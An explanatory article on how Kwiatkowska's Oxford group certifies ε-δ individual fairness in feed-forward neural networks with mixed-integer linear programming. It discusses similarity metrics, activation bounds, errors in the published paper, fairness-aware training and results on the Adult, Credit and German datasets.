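# How Marta Kwiatkowska's group certifies individual fairness in neural networks

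## Individual fairness and the measure of who counts as similar

Individual fairness requires a model to give similar outputs to similar individuals. It matters wherever models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for proving an upper limit on how far a trained neural network's outputs can differ between any two people who count as similar. The limit holds even for people whose data nobody has collected yet.

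Elias Benussi, Andrea Patane, Matthew Wicker and Marta Kwiatkowska at the University of Oxford did the work with Luca Laurenti at TU Delft. All but Benussi had already worked together on robustness. In 2020 and 2021, they published methods for certifying that small changes to an input cannot greatly alter the output of a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions. The European Research Council funded the fairness paper through its FUN2MODEL project.

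The paper deals with feed-forward networks, which turn a list of numbers into an output through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function called the activation function. In symbols, unit j computes φ_j = Σ_k W_jk ζ_k + b_j and outputs ζ_j = σ(φ_j), where the ζ_k are the outputs of the previous layer. The input x describes a person with numbers such as age, income, and a 0 or 1 for each category of occupation. The output f(x) is a predicted quantity or the probability of a class, such as default on a loan. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to fit past data, which can reflect past discrimination.

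### Group and individual fairness

Group fairness compares statistics across demographic groups. Its simplest version, statistical parity, requires that each outcome go to the same share of every group; other versions equalise error rates. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, argued that a model can pass such a test and still treat individuals badly. In one of their examples, a firm interviews minority applicants at the same rate as others, but passes over qualified ones and invites unqualified ones to justify turning the minority away later.

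Their alternative starts from a distance d(x, y) that expresses how alike two people are for the task at hand. A model M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y,

where D measures the difference between the two distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the gap between the two probabilities of a yes. Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the case of two college applicants with similar grades from the same school, one from a less wealthy family. Their distance is 0.01. If the model scores them 0.9 and 0.7, the gap of 0.2 is far above what the condition allows.

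Dwork and colleagues also worked out when this condition guarantees statistical parity. If all distances are at most 1, the largest gap in outcomes that a fair model can produce between two groups equals the "earthmover distance" between them, which is the smallest average distance one group must be shifted to match the other. A fair model must therefore treat groups that are alike under d nearly equally, but it can treat groups that are far apart differently. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population and almost all its members fall in the low-credit cluster. Requiring both parity and the Lipschitz condition then leaves little choice but to show everyone the same mix of loan offers.

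Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle, although many technical papers have assumed they do. Individual fairness echoes Aristotle's maxim that like cases be treated alike, but the maxim gives no guidance until someone decides which similarities matter, and egalitarian concerns can inform that decision. Suppose a college panel concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from group A on the SAT, the American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The panel can impose statistical parity, or it can build the 100 points into the metric, so that an applicant from group A with 1500 counts as similar to one from group B with 1600. Either way, it acts on the same belief about injustice. Binns also argues that individual fairness does not amount to judging people case by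 case, since any two people with the same recorded features still get the same output.

Binns is persuasive about the principles, but the arithmetic conflict remains. The metric determines how far an individually fair model can depart from parity, and a model builder who wants both individual fairness and parity has to change the metric or relax one of the two requirements.

### The ε-δ definition

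Benussi and colleagues use a variant of the Lipschitz condition that they take from John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, who in turn credit the idea behind it to Dwork and colleagues. Choose a distance d_fair and two numbers ε ≥ 0 and δ ≥ 0. A network f is ε-δ individually fair if, for all inputs x′ and x″ in the input space X,

d_fair(x′, x″) ≤ ε implies |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ.

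ε sets how close two people must be to count as similar, and δ sets how much their treatment may differ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the default probabilities for any two applicants within 0.1 of each other may differ by at most five percentage points.

The Lipschitz condition limits the difference between two people's outputs to the distance between them, so a pair at distance 0.01 may differ by at most 0.01. The ε-δ form applies the same limit, δ, to every pair within distance ε and does not directly limit pairs farther apart. A network that scores people with probabilities and satisfies the Lipschitz condition is fair with δ = ε for every ε. But a network that is fair for ε = δ = 0.1 might still give two nearly identical applicants scores that differ by 0.1, which would violate the Lipschitz condition. Because a single ε describes a network's fairness only coarsely, Benussi and colleagues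 repeat their computation for values from 0.01 to 0.25.

One pair that violates the property is enough to refute it. This fits the argument by Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, that notions of individual fairness should rest on comparisons and that any failure should leave finite evidence. Proving the property is harder, because it means finding δ_max, the largest output difference over all pairs within ε. The 2022 method computes an upper bound on δ_max, called δ*, by recasting the search as a mixed-integer linear programme, which standard solvers can handle. The network is therefore guaranteed to be fair for any δ of at least δ*.

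The task resembles verifying adversarial robustness, the property that no tiny change to an input flips a network's answer. A robustness verifier starts from a given input, such as an image, and proves that no small change to its pixels alters the label, which is local certification. In the fairness problem, both x′ and x″ are unknowns that can lie anywhere in the input space, and the solver has to bound the worst pair, which makes the certification global. A lender who certified the neighbourhood of each of 1,000 past applicants would still have proved nothing about two new applicants compared with each other. Robustness verifiers also rely on approximations that hold near the given input, which do not carry over to the fairness problem. John and colleagues solved the global problem for linear and kernel models, which are much simpler than neural networks.

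### Three distances

Everything so far leaves d_fair open. Benussi and colleagues work with three kinds.

The simplest similarity measure is a weighted ℓp distance, d_fair(x′, x″) = (Σ_i θ_i |x′_i − x″_i|^p)^(1/p), with one weight θ_i per feature. If a sensitive feature such as sex has weight zero, two applicants who differ only in that feature are at distance zero. The experiments use infinite p, so the distance is the largest weighted gap on any single feature, and they give all non-sensitive features the same weight. Two people are therefore similar if they differ by no more than a fixed tolerance on each non-sensitive feature. John and colleagues allow a separate tolerance for each set of features. With zero tolerance on all non-sensitive features, their scheme reduces to the rule that people who differ only in a protected attribute must get the same decision.

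Such a distance does nothing about proxies. Postcode can reveal race, and two applicants with different postcodes may be too far apart under the weighted distance for the definition to protect them. The Mahalanobis distance is meant to deal with this:

d_fair(x′, x″) = √((x′ − x″)ᵀ S (x′ − x″)).

S is a square, positive semi-definite matrix, so the quantity under the root is never negative. If S is the identity matrix I, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. Other choices of S shrink or stretch particular directions.

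Benussi and colleagues learn S from data, following a recipe from SenSR, a 2020 method of training for individual fairness. The recipe first turns the sensitive feature into the thing to predict. For a feature with K recorded values, one fits a softmax model, a standard linear classifier, to the non-sensitive features x:

p(value k) = exp(a_k·x + b_k) / Σ_m exp(a_m·x + b_m).

Each weight vector a_k is a direction along which the other features predict the sensitive one. If the sensitive feature is continuous, linear regression replaces the softmax model, and if there are several sensitive features, one fits a model for each. The weight vectors form the columns of a matrix A, and their span is the sensitive subspace. If P is the matrix that projects onto this subspace, then S = I − P. Multiplying the difference between two people by S removes the part in the sensitive subspace, and the distance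 is the length of what remains.

In a simple example, the two non-sensitive features are income and length of credit history, both standardized, and the fitted model yields one sensitive direction, a = (0.6, 0.8). This vector has length 1, so P = aaᵀ = [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] and S = [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]].

| Difference between two applicants | After multiplication by S | Distance |
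|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), along a | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0), income only | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.8 |
| (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to a | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 |

Any multiple of a also has distance zero, so an applicant who is 3 units ahead of another in income and 4 in credit history counts as identical to them. In this small example, a linear score that treats everyone at distance zero alike must be a multiple of 0.8 × income − 0.6 × history, so if more income raises the score, a longer credit history has to lower it. This restriction is much weaker for the datasets in the paper, which have between 40 and 144 features, because the recipe removes only a few of many directions. Even so, it removes whatever correlates linearly with the sensitive feature, useful or not, and can miss a proxy that works through a more complicated pattern.

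The third kind of distance first passes each person's data through an embedding φ, here a small neural network that produces a new list of numbers, and then applies one of the other distances to the results: d_fair(x′, x″) = d̂(φ(x′), φ(x″)). Benussi and colleagues try it with a one-layer embedding of ten neurons. This distance can capture more complicated similarities but is harder to interpret.

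### Who decides what counts as similar

A proof of ε-δ fairness applies to one particular d_fair. If every distance is multiplied by ten, the same ε covers only pairs that were originally within ε/10 of each other, so the same network passes more easily. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that individual fairness in score prediction can be manipulated in this general way, and argues that it is a very weak notion for some choices of features and metric. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, calls the need to construct a metric for each task the most significant barrier to using individual fairness.

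Fleisher raises a deeper objection by describing two admissions systems. One has learned from old decisions to prefer white applicants, and it predicts success accurately because the university and the job market are full of racism. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to correct for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each system is individually fair under some metric. Anyone who prefers the second must already have judged which uses of race are fair, and the idea of similarity does not supply that judgement. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at best a necessary condition of fairness. A system that rejects every applicant, for example, meets this condition. He adds that some moral values may share no common scale, in which case no single number can express how alike two people are.

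The distances in the 2022 paper already reflect a judgement of this kind, that sensitive features should not affect how similar two people are. Both the weighted distance and the learned Mahalanobis distance match an applicant from group A with an SAT score of 1500 to one from group B with the same score, whereas the panel in Binns's example wanted to match that applicant to one from group B with 1600. Fleisher makes a similar objection to SenSR, that a method requiring insensitivity to protected features gives up the "awareness" in Dwork and colleagues' title, and with it any way to count corrective measures as fair.

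Dwork and colleagues anticipated much of this. They expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They pointed out that lenders already use credit scores as metrics, and colleges use combinations of grades and test results. Publishing these metrics would at least give critics something specific to dispute.

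Where no acceptable metric exists, people's judgements might supply one. Ilvento proposes questioning an arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. Exact distances are hard to state consistently, so most of the questions ask only whether person a is closer to b or to c. The procedure picks one representative person r, uses these triplet questions to sort everybody else by distance from r, and then asks for actual distances at a few points along the ordering. For N people, this takes on the order of N log N triplet questions and far fewer requests for actual distances. The estimated distance between x and y is the difference between their distances from r. By the triangle inequality, this estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than a small rounding error.

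Underestimating the distance is safe for certification because every pair truly within ε is also within ε under the estimate. A certificate for the estimated metric therefore holds for the true one as well. However, two very different people who are equally far from r count as identical under the estimate, so the model must treat them alike for no good reason. Using several representatives reduces this problem.

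Other proposals use different evidence. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) presents two procedures for learning a metric as the first stage in training a fair model. They can use human feedback or hand-picked groups of similar examples. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) has experts score only a small sample of pairs. It notes that no sample can guarantee fairness for all pairs, so it offers a weaker guarantee than a global certificate does.

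In the most recent attempt, *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) drop the hard questions and learn a Mahalanobis matrix from triplet questions alone, allowing for mistakes in the answers. In their model, the chance that an expert picks the truly closer person grows with the gap between the two squared distances. It is 50% when the gap is zero and about 88% when the gap is 2. They prove that their estimate approaches the true matrix as the number of individuals and the number of computing steps grow. They also trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated metric and measured their fairness under both the estimated and true metrics. The two measurements differed by at most 0.6% in the main experiments.

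In those experiments, Olson and colleagues simulated the answers instead of asking people. For each dataset, they drew a "true" metric at random and used it to generate answers for half of all possible triplets, or roughly 840,000 answers for 120 individuals. The results show that the mathematics works if experts behave as the model assumes. They do not address Fleisher's worry about arbiters, that human bias is often systematic. Averaging over more people removes noise but not a shared prejudice, and the algorithm would recover a prejudiced metric as accurately as a fair one. Fleisher advises also checking the model against group statistics, which can reveal a skew that shows up only in the aggregate.

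## Turning the fairness question into a solvable optimisation problem

Once someone has chosen d_fair and ε, the quantity to bound is

δ_max = max |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all x′, x″ in X with d_fair(x′, x″) ≤ ε.

Testing pairs of applicants, or adjusting them step by step with gradients, shows only that δ_max is at least as large as the biggest gap found. Benussi and colleagues use over-approximation to find an upper bound. They replace the true set of similar pairs and their outputs with a larger set that linear constraints and integer variables can describe, then maximise the gap over that larger set.

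Swapping the two applicants flips the sign of the difference, so the absolute value can be dropped and it is enough to maximise f(x′) − f(x″). The weighted sums inside the network are already linear. The remaining non-linear parts are the activation functions and, for most metrics, the distance, which the method bounds separately.

### Bounding the activation functions

The method first finds a range for the input φ of every neuron. In the first layer, φ is largest when each feature with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each feature with a negative weight is at its lower limit, and smallest when these limits are swapped. The ranges of the neurons' outputs then give the ranges of φ for the next layer. In deeper layers these ranges can be too wide, because the calculation ignores that neurons share inputs, but they are never too narrow. They must also cover everyone in X, so they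 are much wider than the ranges in a robustness check, which are narrow enough that any curve is nearly straight over them.

The next step is to cut each range into pieces on which the activation function is either convex or concave. The sigmoid, σ(φ) = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), is convex below zero and concave above it, so one of the cuts must be at zero. On a convex piece, the chord between the two ends lies above the curve and the tangent at the midpoint lies below it, while on a concave piece the reverse is true.

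On [−2, 0], for example, the sigmoid rises from 0.119 to 0.5. At −1, the chord between these endpoints is at 0.310 and the curve is at 0.269, a gap of 0.041. The tangent at −1 is 0.047 below the curve at −2. Cutting the interval at −1 gives two shorter chords, and the larger of their midpoint gaps is about 0.012. Halving a piece divides the error by roughly four.

Tangents from neighbouring pieces rarely meet at the cut between them. At −1, for example, the two new tangents give 0.257 and 0.260. The method keeps the smaller value for the lower bound. Where tangents in the upper bound give different values, it keeps the larger one. This joins the segments into two continuous piecewise-linear bounds, one below the curve and one above it.

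Benussi and colleagues prove that their piecewise-linear bounds converge to the activation function as the number of pieces M grows, and they use M = 32. They report a maximum error of the order of 10⁻⁵ for the sigmoid on [−5, 5], which looks too small. Dividing that range into 32 equal pieces gives an error of about 0.001, and even optimally placed pieces cannot reduce it much below 0.0005. The bounds are valid either way, but somewhat looser than reported.

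### Choosing a segment with binary variables

A solver for linear constraints needs some way to know which segment of a chain applies. For each neuron and each applicant, the MILP has a weight η_l for every grid point φ_l (the cuts and the two ends of the range) and a binary variable y_l for every piece. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and φ is the weighted average of the grid points, φ = Σ_l η_l φ_l. On their own, these conditions would let the solver mix −2 with 2 and cut straight across the curve. So exactly one y_l must equal 1, and the constraint

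y_l ≤ η_l + η_(l+1)

then pushes all the weight onto the two ends of that piece. If L_l and U_l are the heights of the lower and upper chains at φ_l, the neuron's output ζ can be anything that satisfies

Σ_l η_l L_l ≤ ζ ≤ Σ_l η_l U_l.

With grid points −2, −1 and 0, for example, an input of −0.5 puts half the weight on −1 and half on 0. The output can then lie anywhere between 0.376 and 0.384, and the true value is 0.378.

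Even a small network needs many binary variables. One with two hidden layers of 16 units and one output has 33 neurons, so with 32 pieces and two applicants it needs 2,112 binary variables.

The ReLU activation, max(0, φ), is much cheaper, since it consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, a 2023 survey of certification methods, give the standard encoding for a neuron whose input range [l, u] contains zero. It uses one binary variable s:

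ζ ≥ 0, ζ ≥ φ, ζ ≤ u·s, ζ ≤ φ − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 0 forces ζ = 0, and setting s = 1 forces ζ = φ, so the encoding is exact. A neuron whose range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no binary variable. In the survey's worked example, one of four hidden neurons never receives a negative input, which leaves three binary variables. This saves fewer variables in fairness problems than in robustness problems, because ranges computed over the whole input space contain zero more often.

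The chains are also exact for ReLU if zero is a grid point. Benussi and colleagues say that any number of pieces is enough, but their rule for cutting does not by itself require a cut at zero, because ReLU is convex over its whole range. A single chord over [−2, 2] would equal 1 at zero, where ReLU equals 0.

Robustness verifiers can usually ignore a final sigmoid. The label depends only on whether the predicted probability is above one half, and because the sigmoid is increasing, this happens exactly when φ is above zero. A fairness check compares two probabilities, and the same difference in φ can produce a large or small difference in probability. A difference of 0.4 in φ changes the probability by 0.10 if the two values are centred on 0, but by only 0.018 if they are centred on 3. Even a ReLU classifier therefore needs the approximate chains for its last neuron. A ReLU network that predicts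 a quantity has no final sigmoid, so its encoding can be exact.

### A box around the similar pairs

The weighted ℓ∞ distance needs no approximation, because it is at most ε when θ_i |x′_i − x″_i| ≤ ε for every feature i, and these conditions are linear. For other values of p, a box of the same kind contains all the similar pairs. If the distance uses an embedding, the MILP encodes the embedding network in the same way as f and applies the constraint to the embedding network's outputs.

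The Mahalanobis distance takes more work, because the differences it allows fill an ellipsoid. The method first diagonalises S, writing UᵀSU = Λ. The columns of U are the eigenvectors of S, which are perpendicular directions that S only stretches or shrinks, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the corresponding factors, the eigenvalues. In the rotated coordinates z = Uᵀ(x′ − x″), the condition d_fair(x′, x″) ≤ ε becomes

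Σ_i Λ_ii z_i² ≤ ε².

No single term can exceed the sum, so |z_i| ≤ ε/√Λ_ii for each i. These inequalities are linear in x′ and x″ and describe a box that contains the ellipsoid.

For the learned metric, S = I − P, so the only eigenvalues are 0, for directions in the sensitive subspace, and 1, for directions perpendicular to it. Where the eigenvalue is 0, the metric counts differences as zero, so z_i has no limit and the two applicants can be as far apart in that direction as the input space permits.

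In the remaining k directions, the true region is a ball of radius ε and the box is a cube that extends ε each way from the centre, so its corners are at distance ε√k. With 40 features, as in the Adult income dataset, and four sensitive directions, k would be 36 and the corners would be at 6ε. A computation for ε = 0.1 would also cover some pairs that are 0.6 apart, and δ* could come from a pair that the definition of fairness does not restrict. If we ignore errors in the activation bounds, the result lies between δ_max for ε and δ_max for 6ε.

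How much the cube overestimates the possible change in output depends on the network. The cube allows six times as much change as the ball if the output is a linear score with equal weights on all 36 rotated coordinates, but the same amount if the score depends on only one of them. Because all k directions have the same eigenvalue, any rotation among them gives another valid cube. The method uses only one cube, but adding the constraints of a second would trim the corners of the first without excluding any similar pairs.

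### Two small networks

For example, the two-feature metric from the previous section has the sensitive direction (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between two applicants is |0.8Δ₁ − 0.6Δ₂|, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are their differences in income and length of credit history. Suppose both features are scaled to between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1. Only one direction has eigenvalue 1, so the box is exact here and any looseness comes from the sigmoid.

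The network σ(4x₁ − 2) scores applicants on income alone and receives no sensitive feature as input, yet it can give similar applicants very different scores. Applicants (0.9375, 1) and (0.0625, 0) count as similar because their distance is 0.8 × 0.875 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.1. Their scores are 0.852 and 0.148, and no similar pair differs by more, so δ_max is about 0.70. Even for ε = 0, δ_max is 0.64, because (0.875, 1) and (0.125, 0) are at distance zero.

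The network σ(4(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)) scores applicants only on the combination that the metric measures. For two applicants within ε = 0.1 of each other, the inputs to the sigmoid differ by at most 0.4, so δ_max is about 0.10.

Working through the MILP by hand with coarse grids, first with a single cut at zero and then with each piece halved, gives these bounds:

| Network | δ_max | δ* with 2 pieces | δ* with 4 pieces |
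|---|---|---|---|
| σ(4x₁ − 2) | 0.704 | 0.757 | 0.710 |
| σ(4(0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)) | 0.100 | 0.235 | 0.119 |

The coarse grid loosens the bound only slightly for the income-only network but more than doubles it for the fairer one. The MILP has a separate copy of the network for each applicant, so the solver can put one output on the upper chain and the other on the lower chain. The width of the band between the chains therefore adds directly to δ*, even if the two applicants are identical. This is why proving that a network is very fair takes a finer grid than proving that it is moderately fair. With two pieces, the fairer network would get a bound of 0.163 for ε = 0, where the true value is zero. With 32 pieces, the excess drops below 0.001.

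### What the solver returns

MILP solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear programme, which is comparatively easy to solve and whose optimum is an upper bound on δ*. The solver then picks a binary variable with a fractional value and creates two subproblems, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1. Any solution in which every binary variable is 0 or 1 gives a lower bound on δ*. The solver discards any subproblem whose upper bound is below the best lower bound so far, and it stops when the upper and lower bounds on δ* are close enough. Benussi and colleagues set this precision to 10⁻⁵.

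After every step k, the solver has two numbers with

δ_k^L ≤ δ* ≤ δ_k^U.

This makes the method "anytime", meaning that a user can stop the solver early and still have a valid certificate for any δ of at least δ_k^U. More computing time lowers δ_k^U to δ*, but closing the remaining gap to δ_max requires a finer grid or a tighter treatment of the metric.

The lower bound δ_k^L applies to the relaxed problem, where outputs can lie off the true curve and the pair can be in a corner of the box, more than ε apart. A value of 0.3 therefore doesn't show that the network treats some similar pair differently by 0.3. To check the solver's pair, one can measure its distance and run the real network on it. If the distance is at most ε, the pair disproves fairness for every δ below the actual difference in outputs. If the distance is greater, the pair doesn't settle whether the network is fair. In *CertiFair*,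 Khedr and Shoukry designed a verifier that either proves its fairness property or provides a counterexample.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang call a method complete if it never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only when one exists. The 2022 method is sound but, in general, not complete. But for a ReLU network that predicts a quantity, with zero on the grid and a weighted ℓ∞ distance, the MILP is exact, so δ* equals δ_max.

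The MILP can be very slow to solve. Benussi and colleagues estimate that the time for each linear programme grows with the cube of the product of M, the width and the number of layers. Doubling either the width or the number of pieces, which makes the grid finer, therefore multiplies the time by eight. Diagonalising S takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features, but is done only once. The number of linear programmes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* therefore stops the solver early, with a limit of three minutes per certificate. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (2023) avoids the MILP for neighbourhoods of single individuals by using a box parallel to the original features and bounding the outputs in two passes through the network.

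### Errors in the printed argument

The method is sound because it never underestimates δ_max. Any two applicants within ε of each other, together with the values that the real network computes for them, satisfy all the constraints of the MILP, because each neuron's input is in its range, its output is between the two chains, and the difference between the applicants is in the box. The MILP's maximum is therefore at least δ_max, and the solver's upper bound is at least as large as that maximum.

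The published text departs from this argument in several places. The most serious is in the full statement of the MILP, which limits each rotated coordinate to ε²/√Λ_ii, although the derivation just before it gives ε/√Λ_ii. For ε below 1, this shrinks the box and excludes pairs that the definition covers. At ε = 0.1, the fairer of the two small networks would get a bound of about 0.01 on a fine grid, although its outputs for similar applicants can differ by 0.10. The same line has U where the derivation has Uᵀ, which in general rotates the coordinates the wrong way.

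These errors appear in both the proceedings and extended versions of Benussi and colleagues' paper. They are most likely misprints, because the proof in the extended version's appendix uses ε and Uᵀ. The README of Elias Benussi's code repository, *nn-cert-individual-fairness*, lists the solvers Gurobi and CBC but does not show which formula the experiments used. If the code did contain ε², a Mahalanobis result reported for ε = 0.2 would be a guarantee only for ε = 0.04. The weighted ℓ∞ results would not change.

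The claim in that appendix that any pair inside the box has d_fair ≤ ε is false at the corners. Soundness needs the converse, that any pair with d_fair ≤ ε is inside the box, which the derivation in the main text establishes.

Theorem 1, the soundness theorem, is also wrong as printed in both versions. According to the theorem, the network is fair for any δ ≥ δ*, where δ* is the difference between the network's real outputs for the pair at which the MILP reaches its maximum. The income-only network with two pieces is a counterexample. Several pairs tie for the maximum of 0.757, including (1, 1) and (0.125, 0). The real outputs for this pair are 0.881 and 0.182, which differ by 0.698. But δ_max is 0.704, so the theorem would certify a value slightly too low.

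The theorem can be corrected by defining δ* as the maximum value of the MILP itself, and using the upper bound δ_k^U if the solver stops early. The corrected theorem holds, and the appendix's proof already uses that maximum. This definition also fits the paper's remarks that the reported δ* gets tighter when the solver runs longer, as an upper bound would.

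## Training fairer networks and what the experiments measured

Benussi and colleagues tested their method on four public datasets that fairness researchers often use. Three are about people, and each row of the fourth, Crime, describes a community.

| Dataset | Prediction | Rows | Features | Smaller class | Sensitive features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 45,222 | 40 | 24% | Sex, race |
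| Credit | Default on payments | 30,000 | 144 | 22% | Sex |
| German | Good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 58 | 30% | Personal status and sex |
| Crime | Violent crimes per 100,000 people | 1,993 | 97 | (a quantity) | Shares of four racial groups |

### Certifying ordinary networks

The first experiments certified networks trained with fairness through unawareness (FTU), which means deleting the sensitive features, then training as usual. The networks had one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons, and ε ranged from 0.01 to 0.25. The solver had 180 seconds for each certificate. That seems roughly enough for small networks, because in a separate test at ε = 0.2, most of the improvement in δ* came within the first 200 seconds.

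δ* rose with ε on every dataset. Benussi and colleagues report that it exceeded 0.5 for each model by ε = 0.25, and they infer that two people this similar would end up in different classes. The inference would hold for δ_max, since two probabilities more than 0.5 apart must lie on opposite sides of 0.5. But δ* is an upper bound, and the real gap may be smaller. "Each model" also fits badly with the paper's own appendix, where FTU networks at ε = 0.2 have an average δ* of only 0.090 on German and 0.230 on Credit. The case against FTU is much stronger on Adult, where the average is 0.848.

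Deeper networks tended to have lower δ*, the reverse of the usual pattern in adversarial robustness. Benussi and colleagues tentatively suggest that with more layers, the output depends less on the exact value of any one feature and more on non-linear combinations of features. In *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Doherty, Wicker and colleagues (2023) saw the same tendency more often than not on Adult and on US census data, while wider networks were less fair. Their gradient-based search for unfair pairs can underestimate δ_max, whereas the solver's bounds can overestimate it. Because the two methods agree despite erring in opposite directions, the tendency is probably real for small networks like these.

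The 2022 result may also have arisen simply because the deeper networks' outputs varied less for everyone. Benussi and colleagues' heat maps don't rule this out, because they plot δ* without accuracy.

The largest networks in the certification tests had two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons each. Benussi and colleagues trained them on Crime and still got non-trivial bounds in three minutes. δ* seemed to grow with network size, but most likely because the solver ran out of time, so this test doesn't show whether larger networks are less fair. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, a later paper that Wicker co-wrote, puts the limit for global certification much lower, at a few dozen hidden neurons.

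### Adding fairness to the loss

A certificate only measures a network. To make networks fairer, Benussi and colleagues change the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. For a training example x with label y, the new loss is

λL(f(x), y) + (1 − λ)|f(x) − f(x*)|,

where L is the ordinary prediction loss and x* is the person within ε of x whose output differs most from f(x). With λ = 1 this is ordinary training, and with λ = 0 only fairness counts. Benussi and colleagues use λ = 1 for the first half of training and λ = 0.5 for the second.

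The algorithm draws a batch of examples and builds the MILP for the network's current weights. For each example x, it fixes one of the two applicants in the MILP at x and has the solver find the other, x*. Because the MILP is an over-approximation, x* is only approximately the worst case. The algorithm then runs the real network on every x*, computes the loss and takes a gradient step. This step changes the weights, so the algorithm builds a new MILP for the next batch.

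The income-only network from the previous section, σ(4x₁ − 2), shows what the extra term does. It scores applicant (0.9375, 1) at 0.852, which is 0.704 above the worst match at ε = 0.1. If this applicant's label is 1 and L is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the prediction loss is −ln 0.852 = 0.160. With λ = 0.5, the total is 0.432. A network that gives everyone 0.5 has a higher prediction loss, 0.693, but no gap, so its total is 0.347. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the network rely on differences that the metric counts or by moving all the outputs closer together.

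### SenSR and the claimed guarantee

The main rival is SenSR, which Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, designed around the same learned Mahalanobis distance. For a training example (x, y), SenSR uses gradients to look for an input x̃ that makes

L(f(x̃), y) − μ d_fair(x, x̃)²

as large as possible. It then trains the network to predict y for x̃. The number μ is a price on distance, which the algorithm adjusts to keep the average squared distance within a budget ε.

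SenSR therefore searches for similar people whom the network gets wrong, while the MILP method searches for the widest gap in outputs, whatever the label. SenSR's budget is an average, so one x̃ can be far from its original if others stay close. Benussi and colleagues say they used ε = 0.2 to train networks with both methods. In their method, ε is a maximum distance. If they passed the same number to SenSR's code, it allowed a root-mean-square distance of √0.2, or about 0.45. On Adult, Yurochkin and colleagues had used a budget of 0.001.

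Yurochkin and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee for SenSR, although Benussi and colleagues say the method has no formal guarantee. If an accurate and fair model exists and training finds the optimum, then replacing people's data with similar data cannot raise the average loss over the population by much. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples. Because the guarantee covers only the average loss, it does not bound δ_max.

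Benussi and colleagues write that their method is "guaranteed to outperform SenSR" in certified fairness up to ε = 0.2, but their algorithm does not guarantee this. The loss covers output gaps only for pairs that include a training example, while δ* covers every pair in the input space. Training also minimises a sum of these gaps and the prediction loss, so it can leave a large gap for one person if that improves predictions elsewhere. Gradient descent may not find the minimum of this sum either.

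A fairness term that checks only near training points can miss unfairness elsewhere. Suppose income is the only feature, ε = 0.05, and every training applicant has an income below 0.4 or above 0.6. If a network gives a score of 0.1 to everyone with an income up to 0.48 and 0.9 to everyone at 0.52 or above, its fairness term is zero, because no one within 0.05 of a training applicant is near the jump. But two new applicants with incomes of 0.48 and 0.52 count as similar, and their scores differ by 0.8.

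*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* describes a loss of this type as a local constraint. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, explain that for training itself to guarantee fairness, a verifier must prove the starting network fair, and there must be a proof that every update keeps it fair. The 2022 method instead gets its guarantee from certifying the finished network, and it outperformed SenSR in experiments.

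### What training achieved

To compare the methods, Benussi and colleagues trained networks with one or two hidden layers and at most 64 neurons per layer, then certified them at ε = 0.2 under the Mahalanobis distance. The appendix gives these averages for the three classification tasks:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | δ* | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
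| Adult | FTU | 0.831 | 0.718 | 0.848 | 0.663 |
| Adult | SenSR | 0.694 | 0.743 | 0.063 | 0.550 |
| Adult | MILP | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.006 | 0.600 |
| Credit | FTU | 0.817 | 0.648 | 0.230 | 0.014 |
| Credit | SenSR | 0.743 | 0.687 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Credit | MILP | 0.779 | 0.699 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| German | FTU | 0.751 | 0.623 | 0.090 | 0.384 |
| German | SenSR | 0.705 | 0.719 | 0.107 | 0.295 |
| German | MILP | 0.685 | 0.719 | 0.002 | 0.304 |

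Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The equalised odds difference is the largest gap between demographic groups in either the true-positive or the false-positive rate, so lower is better.

MILP training gives the lowest δ* on all three datasets but reduces accuracy. On Adult, accuracy falls from 0.831 to 0.715, which is worse than the 0.76 achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. Balanced accuracy rises from 0.718 to 0.761 because the MILP networks identify more of the high earners, though they misclassify more of the others. With 24% high earners, these figures imply that the FTU networks correctly identify about half the high earners and 94% of the others, while the MILP networks identify about 85% and 67%.

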